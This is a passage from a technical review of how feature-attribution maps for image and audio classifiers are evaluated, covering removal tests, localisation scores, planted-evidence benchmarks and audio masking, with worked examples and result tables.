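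Song and colleagues prove that blurring a map can't add information about the network, but blurring can still make the map more faithful by averaging out noise in the gradient. The blurring experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the random rectangle.

Older ROAR rankings probably reflect this bias to some extent. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ranked Grad-CAM well above integrated gradients. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had been removed. The paper's own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM, but smoothing the method's maps closed the gap.

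ROAR is still in use. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after removing half of the pixels chosen by its new method, lower than for any competing method. Readers need to know how smooth each method's masks are to interpret such a lead, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting this smoothness alongside the score.

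### One fine-tuned network for every method

If the training masks don't come from the maps, they can't leak the class, and one network can serve for all the methods. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, built their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) on this idea. They divide each image into 16 patches and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network with one randomly chosen patch set to zero in half of the training images.
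2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn, restoring the previous one, and record the drop in the logit.
3. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over the test images.

Training and testing use intact images and images with one missing patch in the same proportions. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours and raised its accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92%. The fine-tuned network's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and a VGG-16. The test therefore evaluates a network that is similar, but not identical, to the original.

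Here are some of the scores with and without fine-tuning, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Saliency | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Grad-CAM loses its lead once the network is used to missing patches, so part of that lead probably came from the network's reaction to unfamiliar images. The all-zero reference did worse than the noise reference, even though the deleted patches were also set to zero. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with noise or blur instead of zeros, the rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking.

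The combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranks very differently across evaluations, so a single ranking is weak evidence. It did worse than random in ROAR in 2018, came first among four variants of integrated gradients with Rong and colleagues' fill in 2022, and did badly here in 2024. A similar combination ranked first in Cai and colleagues' ImageNet comparison in 2025.

IDSDS ignores how a map ranks the pixels inside each patch, which measures 56 by 56 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Redundancy is a problem here too. If a photograph shows two dogs in different patches, deleting either one may barely change the output for "dog", although the network uses both. A method that deleted each patch and reported the drop in output would also get a perfect score by construction. This may partly explain BagNet's score of 0.797, since BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of the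 image and single deletions describe such a network almost completely.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) allows larger removals. It fine-tunes the network on images with randomly placed gaps that cover up to a fixed share of the image. The test then removes a random selection of the map's highest-ranked elements, never exceeding that share. For example, if the limit is 10% of a 10,000-pixel image, an evaluator who wants to remove 80% of the top 2,000 pixels can remove only 1,000 of them, not 1,600. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy, and a complementary test removes low-ranked elements.

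The F-Fidelity paper tests its score by adding increasing amounts of noise to a map, which should make it steadily worse, and checks whether the scores rank the maps in that order. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion and ROAR ranked them almost backwards, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.99 with the correct order (signs set so that 1 is perfect), while F-Fidelity reached 0.60. F-Fidelity reached 1 in the three other image settings with this type of network, but so did an older score that removes elements at random without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the random removal.

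ROAR ranks noisier Grad-CAM maps above cleaner ones, which is surprising because noise breaks up compact masks. This may be because noise also destroys the outline that reveals the class. The check is limited, since recognising a noisy copy of a map is easier than ranking two different methods. F-Fidelity also matches only the number of missing pixels in training and testing, not their layout. In the example above, training spreads 1,000 missing pixels over the whole image, but the test could remove half of the pixels in a dog's face.

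### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

Some networks don't need a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The tokens then exchange information through attention. Since attention works with any number of tokens, an evaluator can drop the tokens for the removed patches.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared this with blacking out patches for a ResNet-50. As more patches turned black, the ResNet increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. They call this distortion missingness bias. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

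The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet and a transformer by removing the top-ranked patches under four rankings: LIME's ranking for the network under test, its ranking for a copy trained from a different random start, its ranking for the other architecture, and a random ranking. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, whereas the transformer's own ranking was clearly the most effective at changing its predictions. Retraining with half of the patches missing at random restored the differences between rankings for the ResNet but hardly affected the transformer's results.

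Attention masking has the same effect as dropping tokens but leaves them in the sequence. *Cloak* (2026), which uses it to hide a robot's gripper from the network that controls the robot, gives the formula:

attention = softmax( QKᵀ/√d + A ) V

Q, K and V are arrays computed from the tokens, and d is a scaling constant. A is −∞ in the columns of masked tokens and 0 elsewhere. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so no token receives information from a masked one. The mask has to apply in every layer, or hidden information could spread. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses attention masking for a model that takes images and text, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. Attention masking can also be used on 3D scans such as breast MRI.

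*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and describes token removal as free of missingness bias. That seems too strong, because the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the removed object's silhouette, and a transformer trained only on complete images had no such gaps in its training data. The test also can't rank single pixels, because it removes whole patches, and its results don't carry over to convolutional networks, which can't skip part of an image.

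### Correcting only the output

A transformer isn't protected if the evaluator blacks out its patches instead of dropping them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a vision transformer correctly detected a brain tumour, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan but not the tumour.

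Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits z to Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the network's prediction for the intact one. With two classes, they fit only six numbers, and every local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is missing.

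Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal for methods such as LIME, which create maps by removing parts of the input. An evaluator could also use it in a deletion test, but it could hide the drop in score that the test is meant to measure. If the removed patches contained the tumour, "healthy" is the right answer for what remains, but MCal has been trained to restore the answer "tumour".

The table compares the remedies, including the version of Cai and colleagues' test that updates only the final layer.

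| Remedy | Network tested | Extra computation | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New network for each method and removal level | Maps for all training images and thousands of training runs in the original study | Redundant evidence, negative scores, leakage through masks, preference for compact masks |
| Keeping top pixels and updating the final layer | Original with a new final layer for each method and removal level | About 1% of full retraining | Leakage through masks, advantage for a matching reference input |
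| ROAD | Original | Filling in pixels, with a total runtime under 1% of ROAR's | Leftover information, unnatural fill in large holes, preference for smooth maps |
| IDSDS | One fine-tuned copy | About seven hours for a ResNet-50 | No detail within patches, no combinations of patches |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy | One fine-tuning run and repeated random removals | Gaps more concentrated than in training |
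| Token removal or attention masking | Original, transformers only | Almost none | Visible silhouette, no detail within patches |
| MCal | Original with corrected logits | Fitting one linear layer per removal level | May restore predictions after real evidence is gone |

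## Scoring maps against marked regions and planted evidence

Localisation scores measure how well a map agrees with a region that ought to matter, such as a tumour outlined by a radiologist. Because the evaluator doesn't change the input, no replacement value is needed and the network runs only on ordinary inputs. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which region ought to matter to the network.

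### The scores for one small map

In these definitions, R is the region, K is the number of elements in R, and aᵢ is the map's score for element i, with negative scores set to zero.

- **Pointing game:** a map scores a hit if its single highest element lies in R. The result is the share of hits over many inputs.
- **Energy-based pointing game:** the sum of aᵢ inside R divided by the sum over the whole map. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this ratio relevance mass accuracy.
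- **Relevance rank accuracy:** the share of the K highest-ranked elements that lie in R.
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the evaluator first turns the map into a mask M, usually by keeping every element above a cut-off. The score is the number of elements in both M and R divided by the number in at least one of them.

The map below has 25 scores, and the region consists of the six in bold, which include the centre.

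| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | **3** | **6** | **4** | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | **5** | **8** | **7** | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest score, 9, is in a corner outside the region, so the map misses in the pointing game. Scores inside the region sum to 33 out of a total of 50, so the mass accuracy is 0.66. Five of the six highest scores are inside the region, so the rank accuracy is 0.83. With a cut-off at half the maximum, the mask contains five elements, four of them in the region, so the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

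| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Same scores in random order (average) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Centre element only | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The centre map gets two perfect results without containing any information about the network. Arras and colleagues point out that always pointing at the centre does well in the pointing game on photographs. Scores also need to be compared with the chance level, which for the first three equals the region's share of the map, here 6/25. A mass accuracy of 0.5 is therefore good for a small tumour but poor for a dog that fills 60% of the picture.

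A high IoU also requires the map to fill the region. If a network recognises dogs by their faces and the face takes up a quarter of the dog, a map that marks exactly the face has an IoU of 0.25 but a mass accuracy of 1. However, mass accuracy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so squaring every score in the earlier example raises it from 0.66 to 0.68. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one score per pixel, and the ones that gave the highest mass accuracy involved squaring.

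### How the cut-off changes the order

The method with the highest IoU can change with the cut-off. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise melanoma and compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions with known outlines. The study scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and computed the IoU at 19 cut-offs. The table lists five of the seven methods. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole image regions.

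| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME moves from fourth place to second to first as the cut-off rises and the other methods' masks shrink. Its score stays the same, apparently because its maps mark each image segment either fully or not at all.

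Aksoy proposes the area in the last column as a score that doesn't require choosing a single cut-off. This is an improvement, but two of the paper's figures can mislead. LIME's area is 10% below its IoU only because the cut-offs span 0.9, from 0.05 to 0.95. Dividing the area by 0.9 would give the average IoU. Aksoy also warns that the cut-off can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that figure describes how far the IoU of integrated gradients differs from its own area, and integrated gradients ranked last at all three cut-offs.

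Even after averaging over cut-offs, scaling by the maximum leaves the IoU sensitive to extreme pixels. If the corner score in the worked example were 90 instead of 9, the IoU at a cut-off of 0.3 would fall from 0.86 to 0, while the rank accuracy would stay at 0.83. An alternative is to mark the K highest elements, whatever their values. The IoU is then r/(2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so the two scores always rank maps of a single image in the same order.

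The size of the region also affects the ranking. Grad-CAM's area was 0.046 on small lesions, second to last, and 0.171 on large ones, where it came third. A variant of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image scored 0.096 on both, which put it second on small lesions and second to last on large ones. Some of Grad-CAM's rise is automatic, because a mask covering the whole image has an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image, which was at most 7% for the small lesions and at least 14% for the large ones.

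Localisation scores can contradict each other even when the cut-off stays the same. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected eight image data sets with marked regions and tested six methods on each. When a ResNet-18 was used to tell men from women, integrated gradients had the highest mean IoU (0.344) but the lowest pointing score (0.214) and the lowest insertion score. The correlation between IoU and pointing score ranged from 0.09 to 0.85, depending on the method and network. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than other methods on the two sets of medical scans, but in their own table it had the lowest IoU of the six on both sets and with both networks.

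### When the network looks elsewhere

A more serious objection to all of these scores is that the region shows what a person expects the network to use, which may not be what it actually uses. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects baseball bats by the presence of a player and a glove. A map that correctly marks the player and the glove gets a score near zero, while a map that wrongly marks the bat gets a high score.

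A low score can therefore mean that the map is bad or that the network relies on the background, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. A network that relies on the background can still be accurate on test images, since these usually contain the same accidental patterns as the training images. Some of the marked regions in Saliency-Bench are outlines of the pet or object in the photograph. Zhang and colleagues call agreement with such regions "alignment" and measure faithfulness separately. It seems right to read any localisation score on ordinary photographs as a measure of alignment too.

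Researchers can instead plant the evidence, so that they know part of the correct answer. For images, they do this in ways that range from pasting photographs together to rendering whole scenes. Audio researchers do something similar with partly faked speech and with recordings in which they know when each event happens.

### Grids of photographs

The simplest design places several photographs in a grid and computes an attribution map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's cell. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n by n grid, or 0.25 on the usual 2 by 2 grid.

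The design assumes that evidence for a class appears only in its own cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where features of the second dog influenced the network's output for the first. A faithful map would mark both dogs and lose points. The paper's DiFull test therefore changes the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. Nothing outside a cell can affect that cell's output, so any attribution outside it is certainly wrong.

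They ran the tests with VGG11 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence, computing 2,000 maps per method for each test. In DiFull they also put the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM marked both photographs, although only one could have influenced the output, because it averages the gradient and so gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. Methods based on the gradient at each pixel were nearly perfect, but only because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. DiFull can therefore detect errors like Grad-CAM's, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

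On ordinary grids, Grad-CAM did well, while the gradient-based methods placed positive attribution outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it. Rao and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair because Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while the other methods explain the whole network back to the pixels. When they applied all of them at the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage in such tests thus comes much more from the layer than from its formula. Researchers who propose a new formula should care about this difference, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to choose between finished heatmaps.

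Blurring the maps also helped. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and blurred with a window 257 pixels wide beat Grad-CAM on a grid 448 pixels wide. The test only measures which quarter of the image a map highlights most, so losing detail hardly lowers the score. On ResNet-18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues traced the difference to batch normalisation, a type of layer that recentres the signals. Adding such layers to VGG11 removed the benefit of blurring there too.

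Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use grids with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, so the chance level is 0.5 instead of 0.25. They also count negative scores. Specificity, for example, is the share of attribution on the other photographs that is correctly negative. They measured how consistently a score ranks methods from one grid to the next with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For the share of positive attribution that fell on the target photographs, α with a ResNet-50 was 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on grids from all ImageNet classes. With VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. The methods located the target much less well on grids of two similar mountain dogs, which may be due to the network as much as to the methods. They also acknowledge that a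 map with one marked pixel could get a perfect score.

A grid of four photographs is an unusual input for a network trained on single photographs. Rendered images avoid this problem because the network can train on the same kind of image that the test uses.

### Rendered scenes with questions

Arras and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses rendered scenes of 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the marked region is the object the question is about. Questions about different objects in the same scene have different regions, so a method can't succeed by always marking the most prominent shape. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

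| Method | Mass accuracy, all simple questions | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods. On large objects (over 1,000 pixels in a 128-by-128 image), the gradient overtook integrated gradients, and its gap to LRP shrank from 0.36 to 0.09. The size of the planted object therefore strongly affects the result.

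The settings also affect the scores. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of each method, and SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey reference input and 0.27 with a black one. The scenes have a grey background, so with a grey reference the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero in the background whatever the network does. That probably accounts for much of the improvement.

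The benchmark still assumes that the network uses the object each question is about. To check this, Arras and colleagues examined questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these than on all simple questions, which they take as confirmation. The check is reasonable but a little circular, because it relies on the maps under evaluation. The network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere before it can report the sphere's material, which may well require processing the other shapes.

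### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. These parts are the planted evidence, and they can be removed. To remove the beak, for example, the researchers render the bird again without it, which leaves no hole in the image. Half of the training images had a random number of parts missing, so the altered test images resemble the training data.

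The benchmark combines three kinds of score, each from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the map marks enough of the right parts and leaves out irrelevant ones. The second compares how the map ranks the five parts with how much the logit drops when each part is missing. This score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two, so 0.5 means no correlation. The third measures whether maps for two other species favour the parts each species shares with the bird in the picture.

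| Network | Method | Right parts | Order of parts | Right species | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

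Grad-CAM and integrated gradients do about equally well on VGG16. Their scores differ by 0.01, which is too small to be meaningful given that means from repeated training runs differed by up to 0.039. Grad-CAM does much worse on the other two networks, which a comparison on VGG16 alone would not have shown. Its coarse grid is also a disadvantage here because the parts are small.

The results are weakest in the column for the order of parts, as they were for most of the 24 combinations of network and method in the study. A score of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either the methods can find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important each one is, or a map is too simple a description of the network. The second explanation is plausible because the data contains only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds. A few parts are therefore often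 enough to identify a bird, and removing a single part may barely change the output.

### Rules with more than one object

In the designs so far, the network mostly has to find one object. Kim and colleagues designed images to control how complicated the network's reasoning is. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 possible combinations of objects, and a rule assigns each one a label. In a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In one of the complex rules, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven such rules and checked that the networks were almost always right on new images of every combination.

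A map counts as successful if more than half of its attribution lies on the objects that matter under the rule. Under the two simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Under the five complex rules, the averages fell for every method, and only one variant of LRP, on one rule, succeeded for all the combinations tested. Integrated gradients marked nearly every object in the image under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Irrelevant objects drew attribution away from the relevant ones even when the rule was simple.

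The test proves that the network's output follows the rule, but it doesn't fully determine the correct map. If the large box is present and the small one is absent, the label under the complex rule depends on the small box's absence, which has no pixels to mark. Kim and colleagues expect the map to mark the large box. That is sensible, but a method could fail to mark it because maps represent absence badly, rather than because the method is unfaithful to the network.

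### Inputs that only cancel noise

Even when researchers know where the evidence is, a network may predict better by also using other parts of the input. Suppose input 1 is the sum of a signal and some noise, and input 2 contains only the same noise. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal. Input 2 alone doesn't help predict the label, but subtracting it removes the noise from input 1. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

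If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Gradient × input gives scores of 4 and −3. If a benchmark's ground truth includes only the first input as evidence, the −3 would count as an error, and the mass accuracy computed from absolute values would be 4/7, or 0.57.

According to *XAI-TRIS* (2023), parts of a photograph's background that reveal the general lighting could act as suppressors. Its benchmark hides shapes made of four squares, as in Tetris, in a noisy background. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 of these images and explains how suppressors arise in them. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels next to a shape to estimate and subtract the noise on top of the shape. *XAI-TRIS* also cites a proof by Wilming and colleagues that, for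 a linear model with two inputs, many popular methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high scores.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. Setting input 2 to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so a faithful map has to include it, and doing so would improve the map's score on a deletion test. But a doctor who reads the marked areas of a scan as signs of disease would be misled by a suppressor, and a developer might remove a feature that was helping the network. A poor score on a benchmark with suppressors shows that a map is a bad guide to which inputs carry information about the label, but not that it misrepresents the network.

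### Planted evidence that stands out

Planted objects are often brighter or sharper than their surroundings, and some methods may mark them for that reason alone. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report an experiment designed to separate this effect from what the network has learned.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained networks on three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermark. They trained 25 networks per version, from five random starts on each of five splits of the data. The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

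| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped being a clue. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three sets.

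Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio should have been clearly higher for the confounded networks. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, and what happened when the researchers reversed the image encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels.

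| Method | Explained by presence of the watermark | Explained by confounded or balanced training | Ratio with the watermark, encoding reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Still higher |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | Lower for two of the three kinds of network |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | Lower |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lower |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Higher in some settings |

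Even an edge detector gave 39% in the first column. The reversed encoding is a useful control because it changes the pixel values but not the picture. The integrated gradients result is what the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) would produce with a reference input of zeros, since the bright watermark now has low values.

A second study with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles varied the brightness of whole images. Every method except deconvolution assigned a higher share of attribution to the lightness channel when images were brighter, again largely regardless of training.

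Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mostly on how much a feature stands out and very little on what the network has learned. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is strong evidence for this, because the networks behaved very differently but produced nearly the same maps. The high ratio for networks that had never encountered a watermark is weaker evidence. Their accuracy fell when watermarks appeared, so their outputs depended on the watermark to some extent, and a faithful map could mark it. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the picture underneath. Taking absolute values may have hidden a difference too, because it discards the sign, and a confounded network should treat the watermark specifically as evidence for "dog". The experiment tested five methods, not including the plain gradient or Grad-CAM,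 on one standard type of convolutional network.

The result still casts doubt on other benchmarks. In the images of Kim and colleagues, the objects are white on black, so gradient × input can't mark the background if black has the value 0. With simple rules, gradient × input and integrated gradients were among the methods that passed, while those that failed included the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, none of which multiplies by the input. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score fell far below the threshold, even with simple rules. Clark and colleagues suggest that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate scores in the same way, and they call for planted evidence that matches the brightness and texture of its surroundings.

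### The case for controlled tests

Hesse and colleagues compare their data set of cartoon birds to a laboratory, where researchers give up realism to control every variable. An attribution method is supposed to explain whatever network it is applied to, including one trained on cartoons, so failures on these images still count against it. Hesse and colleagues recommend running such tests alongside tests on natural images. Kim and colleagues describe their scores as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice, because real images are more complicated and their results got worse with real backgrounds.

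The argument is convincing for errors that follow from a method's formula. Grad-CAM marks the second photograph in DiFull because of how it averages gradients, which doesn't depend on the photographs being in a grid. The argument is less convincing for scores that depend on the planted object. In CLEVR-XAI, the gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 when the objects were large, so a method that scores poorly on small objects may do better on large ones. Varying the size and contrast of the planted object can reduce this problem. Another option is to run the same images through two networks, one that relies on the object and one that doesn't, as in the watermark study. If a method marks the object equally strongly for both networks, the marks are evidence only that the object is easy to see.

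## Running the tests on audio

Almost all networks take photographs as pixels, but a recording may be input as a waveform, a spectrogram or a mel spectrogram, depending on the network. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the elements of the map are before removing any of them. This choice determines what removal does to the sound and can change which attribution method scores best.

### What removal does to a sound

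In a waveform, each element is one sample. A spectrogram comes from the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short windows, usually overlapping, and describes each window as a sum of waves. Every bin has a magnitude and a phase (the position of its wave), and most networks receive only the magnitudes. A mel spectrogram merges the frequency bins into bands that get wider towards high frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. Merging loses detail, so there is no direct way to turn a masked mel spectrogram back into the matching sound. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) place their mask on the ordinary spectrogram, compute the network's mel bands from the masked version, and reuse the original phase to produce audio people can listen to.

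Setting a single waveform sample to zero creates a click rather than silence, and the louder the sample was, the louder the click. Zeroing 100 milliseconds comes closer to a real pause, although the sound stops and restarts abruptly. Removing a whole frequency band acts like a filter, such as the one in a telephone line.

Zeroing scattered spectrogram bins is less natural because overlapping windows share samples. Neighbouring bins therefore constrain each other, and most patterns of zeroed bins don't match the spectrogram of any waveform. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) uses windows that don't overlap to avoid such artefacts. A zero also may not mean silence. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) converts magnitudes to decibels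 and subtracts the average training spectrogram, so a zero in the input stands for the average loudness at that time and frequency.

García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested whether any replacement is neutral, meaning that a network detects no particular sound in it. They replaced the whole of each of 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a collection with 527 classes of sound. The table shows the most common top class and its mean probability for AST, a transformer, and PANNs, a convolutional network. SpecAugment is a training method that blanks out stripes of the spectrogram.

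| Network | Zeros | Average level of each frequency | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST with SpecAugment | Silence (0.61) | Mains hum (0.69) | White noise (0.47) |
| PANNs without SpecAugment | Silence (0.33) | Buzzer (0.22) | White noise (0.34) |
| PANNs with SpecAugment | Music (0.19) | Sine wave (0.51) | Static (0.23) |

Predicting "Silence" for an input of zeros is reasonable, but "Silence" is still a class with its own evidence, and one network predicted music instead. The replacement also affects partly masked clips. When noise was the replacement for AST, keeping a random 2.5% of the spectrogram moved the correct class's logit about halfway from its fully replaced value to its original one. With more than 75% kept, the logit rose above the original. An insertion curve can therefore climb steeply at the start under any ordering, so the random control is essential.

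García-Peguinho and colleagues also tracked all 527 logits together. They drew a line from the output for the fully replaced clip to the output for the original clip, and measured how far the outputs for partly masked clips lay from it. Suppose the logits for two classes go from (0, 0) to (4, 0). If a half-masked clip gives (2, 3), it has covered half the distance along the line but lies 3 units to the side. Its total displacement from (0, 0) is 3.6, so the sideways share is 3/3.6, or 83%. In the experiment, this share averaged 41 to 53% for AST and 67 to 77% for the two PANNs networks.

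A deletion score for one class can't show this movement, but not all of it is an error caused by the replacement. In a clip of a dog in the rain, removing the dog should shift the output towards "rain", which also moves it off the line. Each AudioSet class also has its own independent probability here, so changes in other classes don't directly alter the tested class's score. The fully replaced clips are clearer evidence of the problem.

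### Why one gradient gives several rankings

A network that takes waveforms can also have a map over frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues add a layer in front of the network that converts a frequency description y back into the waveform x. The output stays the same, and the chain rule gives the gradient for each frequency:

∂f/∂yₖ = Σₙ (∂xₙ/∂yₖ) × (∂f/∂xₙ)

The gradient for each frequency is the sum of the gradients for all samples, weighted by that frequency's wave. Sample gradients of opposite sign can therefore cancel for one frequency and add up for another. For example, a network that computes f = x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 for the two-sample input (5, 3). We can also describe this input by its average a = 4 and half-difference b = 1, so that x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b.

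| Element | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Output after setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample x₁ | 5 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Sample x₂ | 3 | −1 | −3 | 5 |
| Average a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-difference b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Saliency ranks the two samples equally, but when the input is described by a and b, it assigns all the weight to the half-difference. Gradient × input adds up to 2 in both descriptions but divides that total differently. Neither map is wrong. The network responds to change between samples, and only the second description represents that change as a single element.

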